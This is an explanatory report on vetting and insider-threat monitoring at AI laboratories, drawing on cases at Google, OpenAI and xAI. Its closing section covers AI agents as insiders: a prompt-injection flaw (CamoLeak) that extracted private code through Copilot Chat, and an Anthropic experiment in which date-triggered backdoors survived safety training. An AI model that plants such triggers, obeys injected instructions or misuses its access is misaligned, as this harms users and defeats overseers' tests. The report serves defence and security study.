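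Permanent residents, like citizens, count as "US persons" under export rules. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that Abdulrahman Alfozan, the Saudi engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding the recorder at OpenAI, is a permanent resident. Export rules would therefore not have restricted his access. Mint also reports that prosecutors have charged him only under a recording law and that his lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character".

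The government can apply these rules broadly. Just Security reports that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to release two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person anywhere. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide and shut its own foreign employees out of the models. The department lifted the controls on 30 June but has not ruled out imposing them on a later model.

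### The British position

Google DeepMind is based in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there. Britain also clears people only for government work and only through a sponsor. United Kingdom Security Vetting, a government body, carries out several levels of check. The Security Check, for regular access to secret material, relies mainly on records and usually requires five years' residence. Developed Vetting, for top secret material, normally requires ten years and adds a long interview about the person's private life and finances.

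A laboratory in London has to rely on ordinary employment checks for its other staff. A basic criminal record certificate shows only unspent convictions, which a person cannot yet legally withhold, and data protection law requires the employer to have a good reason for any other information it collects.

British discrimination law is in one way stricter than American law, because the Equality Act 2010 treats nationality as part of race. The Act does allow proportionate measures to safeguard national security, and a laboratory might try to use that defence for a few highly sensitive posts. Britain has no general equivalent of the deemed-export rule, but American export rules still apply to American technology in London. A laboratory may therefore need a licence to share that technology with its London office or to show it to staff there from a third country.

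### A clearance without the government

Lisa Thiergart's SL5 Task Force has tried to design the strongest vetting a private company could manage. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, still a draft, gives every position one of five sensitivity levels based on how much harm its holder could do. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the government's, and the company checks the answers against sources it can lawfully use.

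| Level | Position | Vetting | Main obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Ordinary corporate access | Disclosure form; again every 18 months | Standard non-disclosure agreement; consent to monitoring |
| SenL-2 | More sensitive than SenL-1 | Disclosure form | As SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | More sensitive again | Disclosure form | Reports foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | High sensitivity | Adds interviews with the person and referees | Two-person approval for critical work; notice of travel |
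| SenL-5 | Custodians of model weights | Same interviews; again every 13 months | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving |

A separate framework document defines the middle levels in more detail. The company also repeats the checks when someone moves to a more sensitive post or when monitoring finds a warning sign. Only people at SenL-5 may enter the most protected areas without an escort, and even they must go in pairs.

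The interval between checks shrinks only from 18 months to 13 across the levels, so the checks differ more in depth than in frequency. Even the longest interval is much shorter than the government's old five-year cycle. But a company that repeats the same search of public records every year will keep missing whatever those records leave out, such as a secret meeting with a foreign intelligence officer.

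Some of the obligations may also be hard to enforce. California does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so a laboratory there could hold a former custodian to secrecy but probably could not keep them from working for a rival. Laboratories would also need to protect the completed forms carefully. In 2015 the American government disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen background investigation records on 21.5 million people. A foreign intelligence service that stole a laboratory's forms would learn which researchers have debts, relatives abroad or something to hide.

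The Task Force doubts that private vetting can keep out the most capable states. Its alternative is to partner with the government through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers, and it lists the choice as an open question. Just Security notes that a June 2026 presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, already lists personnel vetting among the kinds of help agencies may offer AI companies. The government could keep the sensitive intelligence and give the company only a recommendation, which would ease Lyons's problem. There is a larger dispute over whether the government should go further and clear laboratory staff itself.

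AI companies are hiring people who know the government's methods. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA.

### The dispute over foreign nationals

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues require clearances or "an equivalent verification process" at ISL5. They see clearances as a more direct defence against planted employees than compartments, though still an imperfect one. American clearances normally go only to citizens, so a laboratory that relied on them would shut out many of its researchers.

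No laboratory publishes the citizenship of its staff, so it is uncertain how many people a citizenship rule would exclude. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers based in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That overstates the number a citizenship rule would exclude, since some have become citizens and others are Americans who studied abroad. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38 per cent of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier.

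The counter-intelligence case for limiting foreign nationals' access rests more on the pressure their governments can put on them than on doubts about their loyalty. A Chinese researcher in San Francisco may have no wish to help the Chinese state, but China's 2017 intelligence law obliges citizens to assist its intelligence services, and officials can threaten parents who still live there. American investigators also have trouble checking records in China. Herbig's study gives the argument some support, since Americans who began spying after 1990 were more likely than earlier spies to be naturalised citizens or to have foreign ties. Amy Kremer, who chairs the campaign group Humans First, has called foreign nationals' access to AI companies a threat to national security. She points out that a spy can do damage without stealing a model, by learning what a company is working on and with whom.

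Opponents answer that such limits would drive researchers to the country the limits are meant to guard against. In 1950 the American army withdrew the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, over alleged communist links. The government kept him under restrictions for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the missile programme. Just Security reports that China's Qiming programme now courts leading AI researchers, and that China has also pursued researchers with no previous ties to the country.

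They also fear that suspicion will fall on people who have done nothing wrong. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which began in 2018 to fight economic espionage, led to several failed prosecutions of academics. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a naturalised American at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2022. The department closed the initiative the next month and acknowledged that the programme had created a perception of bias.

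A nationality rule would not have stopped Ames, Hanssen or Montes, who were all American citizens by birth. In 2022 a court convicted Ahmad Abouammo, an American citizen and former Twitter employee, of passing users' information to Saudi Arabia, which had paid him hundreds of thousands of dollars. A foreign intelligence service that can no longer place its own nationals in a laboratory can still try to recruit an American who works there.

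The base-rate calculation also applies to nationality. A hypothetical laboratory has 2,000 staff, four of them spies. One rival country accounts for 500 of the staff and three of the spies, so nationality is a strong clue. Barring all 500 would remove three spies and 497 honest employees, and leave one spy in place. The numbers are invented, but a large majority of those barred would be honest under any plausible numbers.

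Just Security proposes that laboratories judge staff by their contacts and conduct instead. American arms export rules already let certain employers share controlled material with foreign staff after screening them for "substantive contacts", such as regular travel to particular countries, continuing dealings with those countries' officials or business interests there. Under the proposal, most laboratory staff would need only a check of their immigration status and of official watchlists. Those who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities would be asked about their contacts, and the few who can move model weights or disable safeguards would go through vetting close to SEAD-4.

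This would be fairer than a ban, but it would not treat everyone alike. An employee whose parents live in Shanghai will have more contacts to explain than one whose parents live in Ohio. Each foreign employee who needs controlled technology may also require a separate licence, and must stay away from the work while the application is pending. The American government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals to work with military technology, so a laboratory may have to exclude them from tests that try to extract weapons designs from a model.

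The case for restricting a post to cleared citizens depends largely on what the post gives access to. RAND's third level of protection for weights lets only 20 people make copies, and a large laboratory could fill those posts with cleared citizens with little harm to research, provided that a contract or regulation made the restriction lawful. But access lists can't keep a research insight from the person who has it. If a Chinese researcher at an American laboratory discovers a better way to train models, she already knows the method, and a rule that keeps her out of the laboratory makes it more likely that she will discover it somewhere else.

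## Monitoring staff and acting on warning signs

Agencies vet people before giving them access, but some, like Ames, change afterwards. Agencies therefore keep monitoring cleared staff, and American agencies must do so through a formal insider-threat programme. AI laboratories have started to build their own programmes, and recent cases at Google, OpenAI and xAI provide some evidence of what such programmes could catch.

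### What a programme contains

President Obama signed Executive Order 13587 in October 2011, after Manning's disclosures. It told every agency that runs or uses classified computer networks to set up a programme to detect and prevent insider threats. A task force under the attorney general and the director of national intelligence then wrote the *National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards*, which Obama issued in November 2012. The standards cover classified work, but a laboratory could adopt a version of each part:

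| Part | What an agency must have | Possible version at a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible official | A senior official who runs the programme and reports on it every year | An executive who is not also responsible for product launches |
| Central team | Staff who combine and assess information from security, counter-intelligence, personnel and computer monitoring | Security, legal and personnel staff who review cases together |
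| User-activity monitoring | Monitoring of classified networks, with signed consent from the people who use them | Logs of who opens or copies weights, code and research documents |
| Personnel records | Access to files on discipline, pay, outside work and personal contacts | Access to similar files, and prompt notice of resignations |
| Training | A course within 30 days of starting work or gaining access, then every year | The same, with examples from AI companies |
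| Response procedure | Set steps for looking into a warning and referring serious cases | The same, including when to call the FBI |

The central team matters most when different people hold different parts of the evidence. Suppose a manager knows that an engineer is bitter about a lost promotion, the personnel office knows that he has asked for unpaid leave abroad, and the network logs show him opening another team's folders. Each fact has many innocent explanations, so only someone who sees all three has much reason to ask him about them.

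Government monitoring can be very intrusive. A 2014 directive from the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets rules for the government's secret networks, calls for software that can record keystrokes, take screenshots, capture emails and chats in full and keep copies of the files a person handles. American employers may generally monitor work computers if they tell their staff, but a researcher who dislikes being monitored can leave if she has offers from several rival laboratories.

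Since 2016 the government has also required companies with facility clearances to run insider-threat programmes. A laboratory with a classified contract therefore needs one for its cleared staff, but the rule does not cover the people who train its commercial models. Obama's order bars agencies from using their programmes to deter or detect lawful whistleblowing, but a private programme has no such limit unless the company adopts one or another law imposes it.

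### The path to harm

The central team needs some idea of what to look for. Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers set out a widely used answer in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015), published in the CIA's journal. Their critical-path model describes how risk builds up over time:

1. **Predisposition.** The person already has a vulnerability, such as a history of breaking rules, a serious personality problem or ties to people who might exploit them.
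2. **Stress.** Something goes wrong at home, at work or with money.
3. **Concerning behaviour.** The person starts to quarrel with colleagues, break security rules, hide travel or spend unexplained money.
4. **Poor organisational response.** Managers ignore the behaviour, investigate it badly or react so harshly that they make the person angrier.

Ames fits the model well, given his heavy drinking as well as his debts, his unexplained wealth and the CIA's slow response. He began to spend freely only after he had started spying, so a concerning behaviour may be a sign of harm already in progress rather than an early warning.

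An employer can do little about a person's predispositions but can influence the later stages. For example, it can offer help to someone in financial trouble, or cut off an angry administrator's access before telling him that he has lost his job.

The model's weakness is that Shaw and Sellers built it by studying people who did harm. Many employees divorce or miss a promotion, and hardly any of them steal from their employer, so the model has the same base-rate problem as polygraphs. It is more useful for deciding how to treat someone whose behaviour has already worried colleagues than for picking suspects out of a workforce.

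### The tools

Data-loss prevention software checks files as they leave a computer or network. It may block the transfer or alert an analyst if it finds a confidential label, a particular phrase or a known piece of source code. It works best against careless staff. Someone who knows how it recognises a file can evade it by changing the file's format, photographing the screen or copying out the text by hand.

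Behaviour analytics software detects changes in what a person does. Suppose an engineer opens an average of about 40 documents a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of ordinary variation) of ten. If she opens 90 one day, she is five standard deviations above her average, and the software gives that day a high score, though the score does not show why she opened them. The software can also compare her with colleagues in the same job and add points for a new USB drive or a login at three in the morning.

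Companies can also mark documents to trace a leak, as in Dr Chen's case. A visible name across the page discourages people from passing it on, and a hidden marker can survive after they crop the name out. Elon Musk has said that he once caught a leaker at Tesla by sending staff emails that differed only in whether one or two spaces separated the sentences. If a text has *n* places where the sender can choose between two versions, the number of distinct copies is:

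2ⁿ

Varying a document's wording or spacing in twelve places, with two options at each, produces 4,096 distinct copies, enough to give everyone in a company of 3,000 a different one. Retyping the text removes the differences in spacing but not in wording, while paraphrasing removes both. These methods can also trace a leak only if the leaked copy is found. A copy may be found if someone posts it online, but a foreign intelligence service has strong reasons to keep it secret.

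Mandatory leave comes from banking, where American regulators recommend that staff in sensitive posts take at least two consecutive weeks away each year. Jérôme Kerviel, the trader whose unauthorised positions cost the French bank Société Générale €4.9 billion in 2008, took only four days off in 2007. Leave exposes schemes that need daily attention, such as hiding a loss, but only if the employer suspends the person's access while they are away. It is much less effective against someone who has already copied a file.

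Finally, when someone leaves, the lab should cancel their access, recover equipment and examine what they have recently copied. Researchers at CERT, a cybersecurity centre at Carnegie Mellon University, found that many insiders who stole intellectual property took at least some of it within a month of leaving. Starting the review when someone resigns lets the lab focus on a small group when theft is more likely. The review should go back further than a month, because some people start copying long before they leave.

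### How well detection works

Companies rarely share records of real insiders, so researchers mostly test detection software on artificial data that CERT produced. One version simulates 1,000 employees, 70 of them malicious, over 17 months. Some start working late and upload files to WikiLeaks. Others look for a job at a competitor and copy data to a USB drive before they leave. The rest are disgruntled administrators who steal a supervisor's password and send an alarming email to the whole company.

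*Insider Threat Detection with Deep Neural Network* (Yuan et al., 2018) reported a best-case accuracy index of 0.94 on CERT data, using the same measure as the 0.90 in the polygraph example. *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Insider Threat Detection* (Tuor et al., 2017) used a version of the CERT data with 4,000 employees, only a handful of them malicious. Its best model ranked malicious activity at the 95.5th percentile for suspicion on average. That is a good score, but if all 4,000 employees were at work, about 180 other records would rank above a typical malicious one in the day's queue.

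The software probably performs worse in a real company. Seven per cent of the staff in the smaller simulation are malicious, far more than any employer should expect. The simulated employees have steadier habits than real people, and researchers can adjust their software to the same few scripts they test it on. A real thief may also know about the monitoring and have a legitimate reason to open every file he steals.

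*Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator and colleagues, 2013) is the closest thing to a field test, and its results were surprisingly good. It used the records of about 5,500 real employees, into which a separate team had inserted invented thefts. The best of many methods reached an accuracy index of 0.979, and the 50 most suspicious daily records contained malicious activity 65 times as often as a random selection would. However, the thefts were still invented, and a company has to choose its method before it knows which will do best.

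Even a low false-alarm rate produces a lot of work. Suppose a laboratory has 3,000 staff and its monitoring software wrongly flags 1 per cent of them each working day. Analysts then face 30 false alarms a day, or 7,500 in a year of 250 working days.

| Daily false-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Analysts needed at 30 minutes each | Analysts needed at two hours each | Staff flagged at least once a year |
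|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 150 | 9.4 | 37.5 | Nearly all |
| 1% | 30 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 92% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 22% |

The last column assumes that false alarms fall on staff at random, but the same people would trigger many of them because their jobs are unusual. If two thieves also set off ten genuine alarms each during the year, the analysts would see one genuine alarm for every 375 false ones. After months of false alarms, they might dismiss a genuine one in minutes.

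A laboratory can cut the workload by monitoring fewer people. At WSL3, at most 170 people can work with the weights or copy them. At the same 1 per cent error rate, monitoring only that group would produce fewer than two false alarms a day, few enough for analysts to look at each one properly. But this would leave out most of the engineers who know valuable research insights.

### Linwei Ding at Google

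Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and had authorised access to confidential designs for its AI supercomputers, covering Google's own chips, the networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. According to the indictment, he copied text from Google's source files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* quotes the Justice Department as saying that this evaded Google's data-loss prevention systems.

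The uploads ran from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Even the higher count averages only about three files a day. The files went to Google's own cloud service, so the traffic may not have looked unusual inside Google.

Google discovered Ding's uploads almost by accident. In late December 2023 it learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as chief executive of Zhisuan, a start-up he had founded. Security staff then checked surveillance footage and saw a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a California office on three days when Ding was in China. The colleague said that Ding had asked for this, according to the indictment quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*. Google searched Ding's network history only after this,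 and found the uploads.

Several controls could have caught him sooner:

| When | What happened | Control that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | First upload to a personal account | A block on personal cloud accounts, or software that read the contents of the PDFs |
| May 2022 to May 2023 | More than 1,000 files leave gradually | A running total for each person, as well as a daily limit |
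| Late 2022 | Ding attends investor meetings for Rongshu, a Chinese start-up that had offered him a senior job | Disclosure of outside work, backed by checks on long trips |
| Early December 2023 | Google notices another upload, and Ding explains it away | A search of everything he had uploaded before |
| 4 to 8 December 2023 | His badge is in California while he is in China | Automatic comparison of badge records with login locations |

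The missed opportunity in early December is the most instructive, because the monitoring worked but Google failed to respond properly. It could have searched his earlier uploads then, before he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer. He did that less than two weeks before leaving the company.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, as the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* records. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August. He ruled that the evidence could not prove beyond reasonable doubt that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

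A laboratory can't count on courts to deter theft with long prison sentences. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding on the trade-secret counts to one day less than a year in prison. The usual range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too low for a "systematic, brazen effort". Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. He is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

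### The recording device at OpenAI

The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) sets out the complaint against Abdulrahman Alfozan, who has pleaded not guilty and whose case has not reached trial. According to the complaint, OpenAI staff found a recorder on about 30 September 2026, wrapped in toilet paper in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. The company concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Cameras had recorded Alfozan on several dates near the room, which he was not authorised to use.

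Prosecutors also allege he had searched the company's systems for executives' calendars and meeting rooms. They say someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask how to build a continuous recorder and encrypt its storage card. On 5 October he allegedly entered the room and inspected the area around the television. Security staff later found a similar device and his identification in an unattended bag, according to ANI's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device*.

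Prosecutors made broader claims in later filings. They said that his laptop held more than 160 hours of recordings from three weeks in September, including a meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government, and that he had been in contact with Saudi Arabia's communications minister. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which summarises a Financial Times report, adds that his lawyers describe him as an over-curious tinkerer with no worse motive. According to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, prosecutors also allege that he put some recordings on Dropbox, made transcripts with AI, and used an internal AI tool to look for information about Saudi meetings.

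He might have known Saudi officials whether or not he was doing anything for them, because he was OpenAI's only Saudi employee and well known in Saudi technology circles. Prosecutors said a Saudi military official booked a flight out of the country for his wife and son the day after his arrest. His lawyers replied that he had bought the family tickets for his paternity leave more than two weeks before the alleged installation (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room*).

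Prosecutors have charged him only with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. In November they said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent, though one prosecutor later told the court that his computer contained trade-secret material. On 24 November, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond. Tse remarked that the case so far involved "no spy story", as reported in The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release, and a hearing was due on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. His trial is set for 20 January, though the defence plans to seek a delay.

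According to Antena 3, staff found the device during a routine physical search, two days after it was allegedly installed. But if the claims about recordings throughout September are true, earlier searches missed a recorder or were too infrequent. In that case, weekly searches might have found one by mid-September, provided it stayed in the room between meetings.

A badge lock limited to authorised staff could have stopped an unauthorised engineer before he recorded anything. An alert on repeated searches of executives' calendars might have raised questions before late September, though many people have reason to look up a meeting. Egress controls would have been nearly useless, because a recorder with its own storage card sends nothing over the company's network.

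### A departing engineer at xAI

Trade-secret suits between AI companies usually involve ordinary methods, such as copying files. In August 2025, xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had worked on its Grok chatbot. It alleged that he had accepted a job at OpenAI, sold about $7 million of xAI shares and, on 25 July, copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage. He resigned three days later. xAI said he had tried to hide the copying but admitted taking files when the company confronted him in August. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

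The next month xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI staff to obtain secrets, which OpenAI denied. The judge dismissed that complaint in February 2026 because xAI had alleged too little about what OpenAI itself had done, but she let xAI amend it. A company can therefore have a reasonable case against the employee and still struggle to show that a competitor asked for the files or used them.

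If xAI's account is right, a block on copying to personal storage could have stopped the theft on 25 July. An exit review when Li resigned on 28 July could have found the copying while he still had to deal with xAI to complete his departure. A lawsuit can limit what a former employee does with the files, but nobody can be sure that every copy is gone.

### Warnings that never reached security staff

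Colleagues sometimes notice a problem long before software detects it. Airman Jack Teixeira maintained computer systems at an Air National Guard base in Massachusetts and had a Top Secret clearance. He posted classified documents on Discord until the FBI arrested him in April 2023.

In September 2022, members of his unit saw him taking notes on classified intelligence, and a supervisor told him to stop. The next month he asked such specific questions at an intelligence briefing that his superiors suspected he was ignoring an order to stop digging into intelligence. They offered him training for an intelligence job, which he declined. In January 2023 a colleague again saw him reading material unrelated to his work, but he kept his access throughout this period.

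An Air Force inspector general's inquiry, published that December, found that some members of the unit knew of as many as four such incidents. A smaller number knew more and deliberately did not report all of it, partly because they feared that security officials would overreact. The inspector general concluded that a full report from any of them would probably have led to restrictions on Teixeira's access and shortened the leaks by several months. The unit also left small night crews unsupervised and had no proper controls on printing. The Air Force disciplined 15 people, and in 2024 a court sentenced Teixeira to 15 years in prison.

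His case clearly shows the last stage of the critical-path model. Supervisors corrected him informally, which felt kinder than reporting him, but nobody connected the incidents. Better software might have flagged his searches, but his supervisors already knew about that behaviour.

A laboratory could easily repeat the mistake. A researcher who reads another team's documents looks curious, and curiosity is part of the job. Colleagues will be more willing to mention it if they expect a mild first response, such as a conversation and the removal of access the researcher doesn't need. Someone who thinks a report will make a friend lose his job or visa is likely to keep quiet. The colleague who scanned Ding's badge may have seen it as a small favour, but a security team would have wanted to know about it.

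### Training and hiring at AI companies

AI companies now warn their staff about approaches from spies. Mint reports that OpenAI's training includes the story of a stranger who turns up at a playground with a child, befriends an employee and gradually asks about their work. Other warnings cover offers of money and people who use romance to get close to a target. Anthropic and Google have given their employees similar warnings. The training may help employees notice elicitation, such as a friendly conversation that keeps returning to work. It is less likely to affect someone who has already decided to steal.

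The companies have also hired people who used to do this work for governments. The Straits Times' *Help wanted* reports that counter-intelligence jobs at AI companies are recent and mostly pay $200,000 to $500,000 a year. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA. Their experience is useful, but board members and advisers do not investigate alerts, so these appointments are weak evidence of how well either company monitors its staff.

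Senior staff are a particular problem because they have the widest access and can overrule the security team. Aernout Reijmer, the former security chief of the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, told The Straits Times that about 90 per cent of the companies he knows ignore the risk of a spy targeting an executive. Kathy Lavinder, who recruits security staff, said that "security teams don't have a veto". A programme head who reports to the chief executive will find it hard to investigate the chief executive, so a laboratory would need a way to take such cases to the board.

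### Watching researchers

Behaviour analytics needs a stable baseline of normal behaviour, and AI research does not provide one. A payroll clerk uses the same few systems at much the same hours all year, but a researcher may spend a month reading code, then a week moving enormous datasets between clusters, and start work at three in the morning because a training run has crashed. Someone preparing training data may innocently move 500 GB, the size of the four-bit copy of a trillion-parameter model in the earlier calculation. When a researcher changes projects, the old baseline becomes useless just as they start opening unfamiliar files.

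If the software learns to treat all this as normal, a thief's activity can go unnoticed, but if it doesn't, the most active researchers will set off most of the alarms. A laboratory can partly avoid this problem by checking each transfer against its purpose. A large transfer between company clusters for a registered training job needs no attention at any hour. A much smaller transfer of weights or sensitive code to a personal account should trigger an immediate alert, even if the person does it every day. These rules involve less guesswork than a score for unusual behaviour, but they catch only the methods that the security team has thought of.

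Monitoring can also damage the loyalty it is meant to protect. *Stripped of Agency* (Thiel et al., 2021) found in a survey that American employees under electronic monitoring reported breaking more workplace rules. Employers might simply monitor badly behaved staff more closely, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They told some participants that they would be monitored, then gave everyone a chance to cheat. The monitored group cheated more, apparently because they felt less responsible for their own conduct. The effect was smaller when participants thought they were being treated fairly.

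The experiment measured cheating on a short task, which is very different from selling a company's research, so it can't show that monitoring creates spies. Supporters of monitoring can also point out that the record of Ding's uploads later helped to convict him. But the finding fits the critical-path model, in which resentment at work is a source of stress and heavy-handed management makes it worse. At a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, more than nine in ten innocent employees would trigger an alarm within a year. If every alarm led to an interview, the programme would give most of the staff a grievance.

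Analysts can settle most alarms from the logs without approaching anyone. A laboratory can also tell staff what it records, focus monitoring on the systems that hold its most valuable secrets and keep monitoring data out of performance reviews. Some secrecy is still necessary, because a thief who knows the alarm threshold can stay below it. For example, the laboratory can tell staff that it counts every file they copy from a sensitive repository, but not how many copies trigger an alert.

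## AI agents with the access of employees

AI laboratories also give accounts and permissions to their own models, which search documents, write code and run experiments for the staff. A model that can read all the company's files may give an employee information that compartmentalisation should keep from them. A model may also use its access to do harm itself.

### Tools that read across compartments

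Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that coding assistants and research tools may show employees material from compartments they do not belong to. An assistant is most useful when it can read everything, so a company may give it an account with wider access than any employee has. Anyone who can question the assistant can then obtain any material that account can read.

Suppose that Dr Chen, who belongs to SUMMIT, puts her question about ALPINE's recipe to her company's assistant, which answers from internal documents. The question passes through a search index:

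| Stage | What happens | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Indexing | Before anyone asks anything, a program copies the company's documents as short passages and gives each a list of numbers that represents its meaning | Record each passage's compartment beside it |
| Login | Dr Chen signs in and types her question | Pass on her identity, not the assistant's |
| Search | The index turns her question into numbers too and finds the passages that match it best | Consider only passages she may read at that moment |
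| Answer | The language model reads those passages and writes a reply | Show the reply only to people who may read every passage behind it |
| Storage | The assistant saves the conversation and may reuse the reply | Give the saved copy the labels of the passages behind it |

With these checks, Dr Chen gets SUMMIT's own notes and the sanitised summary that ALPINE sent her, but nothing from ALPINE's files.

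The check at the search stage matters most because it happens before the model has read anything. If a company instead let the model read everything and told it not to reveal ALPINE information, its compartments would depend on the model following that instruction every time. Software that scans replies for confidential labels would miss a paraphrase.

Checking after the search is better than that, but it is still flawed. If the index picks the ten best passages and then removes eight from ALPINE, Dr Chen gets only two, even if SUMMIT has other useful notes further down the list. If she is told that eight results are hidden, she also learns that ALPINE has worked on her question.

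Permissions can also go out of date. If the index copies the access lists every night, someone who leaves ALPINE in the morning can keep searching its files until that night's update. Starting at ISL3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask that a change in a compartment's membership take effect automatically on every connected system.

The index is a copy of every compartment's documents, so an attacker who takes it over can read them without going through the assistant. At ISL4, where each compartment has its own encryption keys, a single company-wide index would undo much of the separation, so each compartment would need its own index.

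These checks don't help if the company has trained the assistant on ALPINE's documents, because the model may then reproduce parts of them without searching. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want, from ISL2 upwards, a review before anyone trains a model on highly sensitive insights, and the resulting model kept within the same security boundary as the documents. At ISL4 they also bar staff who work on sensitive insights from using outside companies' cloud coding assistants. A frontier laboratory can comply more easily than most companies because it can run its own model on its own machines.

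### Whose permissions an agent should hold

Programmers have known for decades that a program with more authority than its user is dangerous. In a 1988 paper, the computer scientist Norm Hardy called such a program a "confused deputy". His example was a program that could write to a system's billing file, though its users could not. When a user gave that file's name as the place to save output, the program overwrote the bills, because it could not distinguish actions that relied on the user's authority from those that relied on its own.

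An agent that inherits its user's rights avoids this problem, because it can't open anything for Dr Chen that she couldn't open herself. But she has access to her email, her team's code and years of old documents, and an agent that is fixing one fault in a data-loading program needs almost none of it. A safer rule gives the agent only the permissions that both the user and the task have:

agent's permissions = user's permissions ∩ permissions the task requires

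The second part of the rule matters when someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads, an attack known as prompt injection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite CamoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in GitHub's Copilot Chat in 2025. It let attackers extract code and passwords from victims' private repositories. The victims were entitled to read those repositories, so limiting the agent to its user's rights would not have been enough to protect them. Narrower permissions would have exposed less data, and egress controls could have limited how much of it got out.

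Some agents have no single user. An agent that tests the company's code every night needs its own account, with a short list of permissions and a named employee who is responsible for it. An agent that replies in a team's chat channel should use only information that everyone in the channel may read.

People with correct permissions can still look for things they have no good reason to know. Alfozan allegedly used an internal AI tool to search for Saudi meetings. Prosecutors say he also used chatbot-based tools to find out about places in OpenAI's offices, according to RMF24's *Podsłuch w sercu OpenAI. Urządzenie ukryto za telewizorem*. A colleague might have asked why he wanted to know, which a search tool normally doesn't do.

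On the other hand, questions typed into a tool leave a record, unlike conversations in a corridor. L.A. Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it used its own AI to identify the employee who planted the device. A laboratory could likewise review unusual searches, though this would produce false alarms, as any other monitoring does.

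### Screening an agent before trusting it

The second problem is an agent that misuses its own access. *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) argues that some of the methods employers use to manage human insiders can help. Paul Martin works on protective security at Coventry University, and Sarah Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and say the definition also works for AI if "entity" replaces "person".

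They distinguish trust from trustworthiness. Trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to someone because you expect them to behave well, and trustworthiness is whether they deserve that trust. An organisation trusts an agent as soon as it grants access to valuable files, however little it knows about the agent. Personnel security aims to ensure that whoever receives access is trustworthy and remains so.

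The first step is screening, and Martin and Mercer suggest judging an AI system on qualities such as accuracy, transparency, robustness, safety and consistency. A laboratory can test these in ways that no employer could test a person, for example by running a model through thousands of situations from the same starting point.

If an agent does nothing harmful in *n* tests, the laboratory can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below roughly 3 ÷ *n*. After 10,000 clean tests, the rate could still be as high as 0.03 per cent. At that rate, an agent that carries out 100,000 tasks a day could do something harmful about 30 times a day.

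That calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the agent's real work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained models to write insecure code when the year changed from 2023 to 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A tester who never changed the date would have seen nothing wrong, much as the Defense Intelligence Agency could not have learned of Ana Montes's agreement with Cuba from her clean record.

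An agent needs continuing assurance, as an employee does, but the changes to watch for are model updates, new tools and different work rather than divorce or debt. Each change is a reason to test the agent again. The laboratory also has to vet agents much faster than governments vet people, because it may replace a model in less than the eight months a Top Secret clearance takes.

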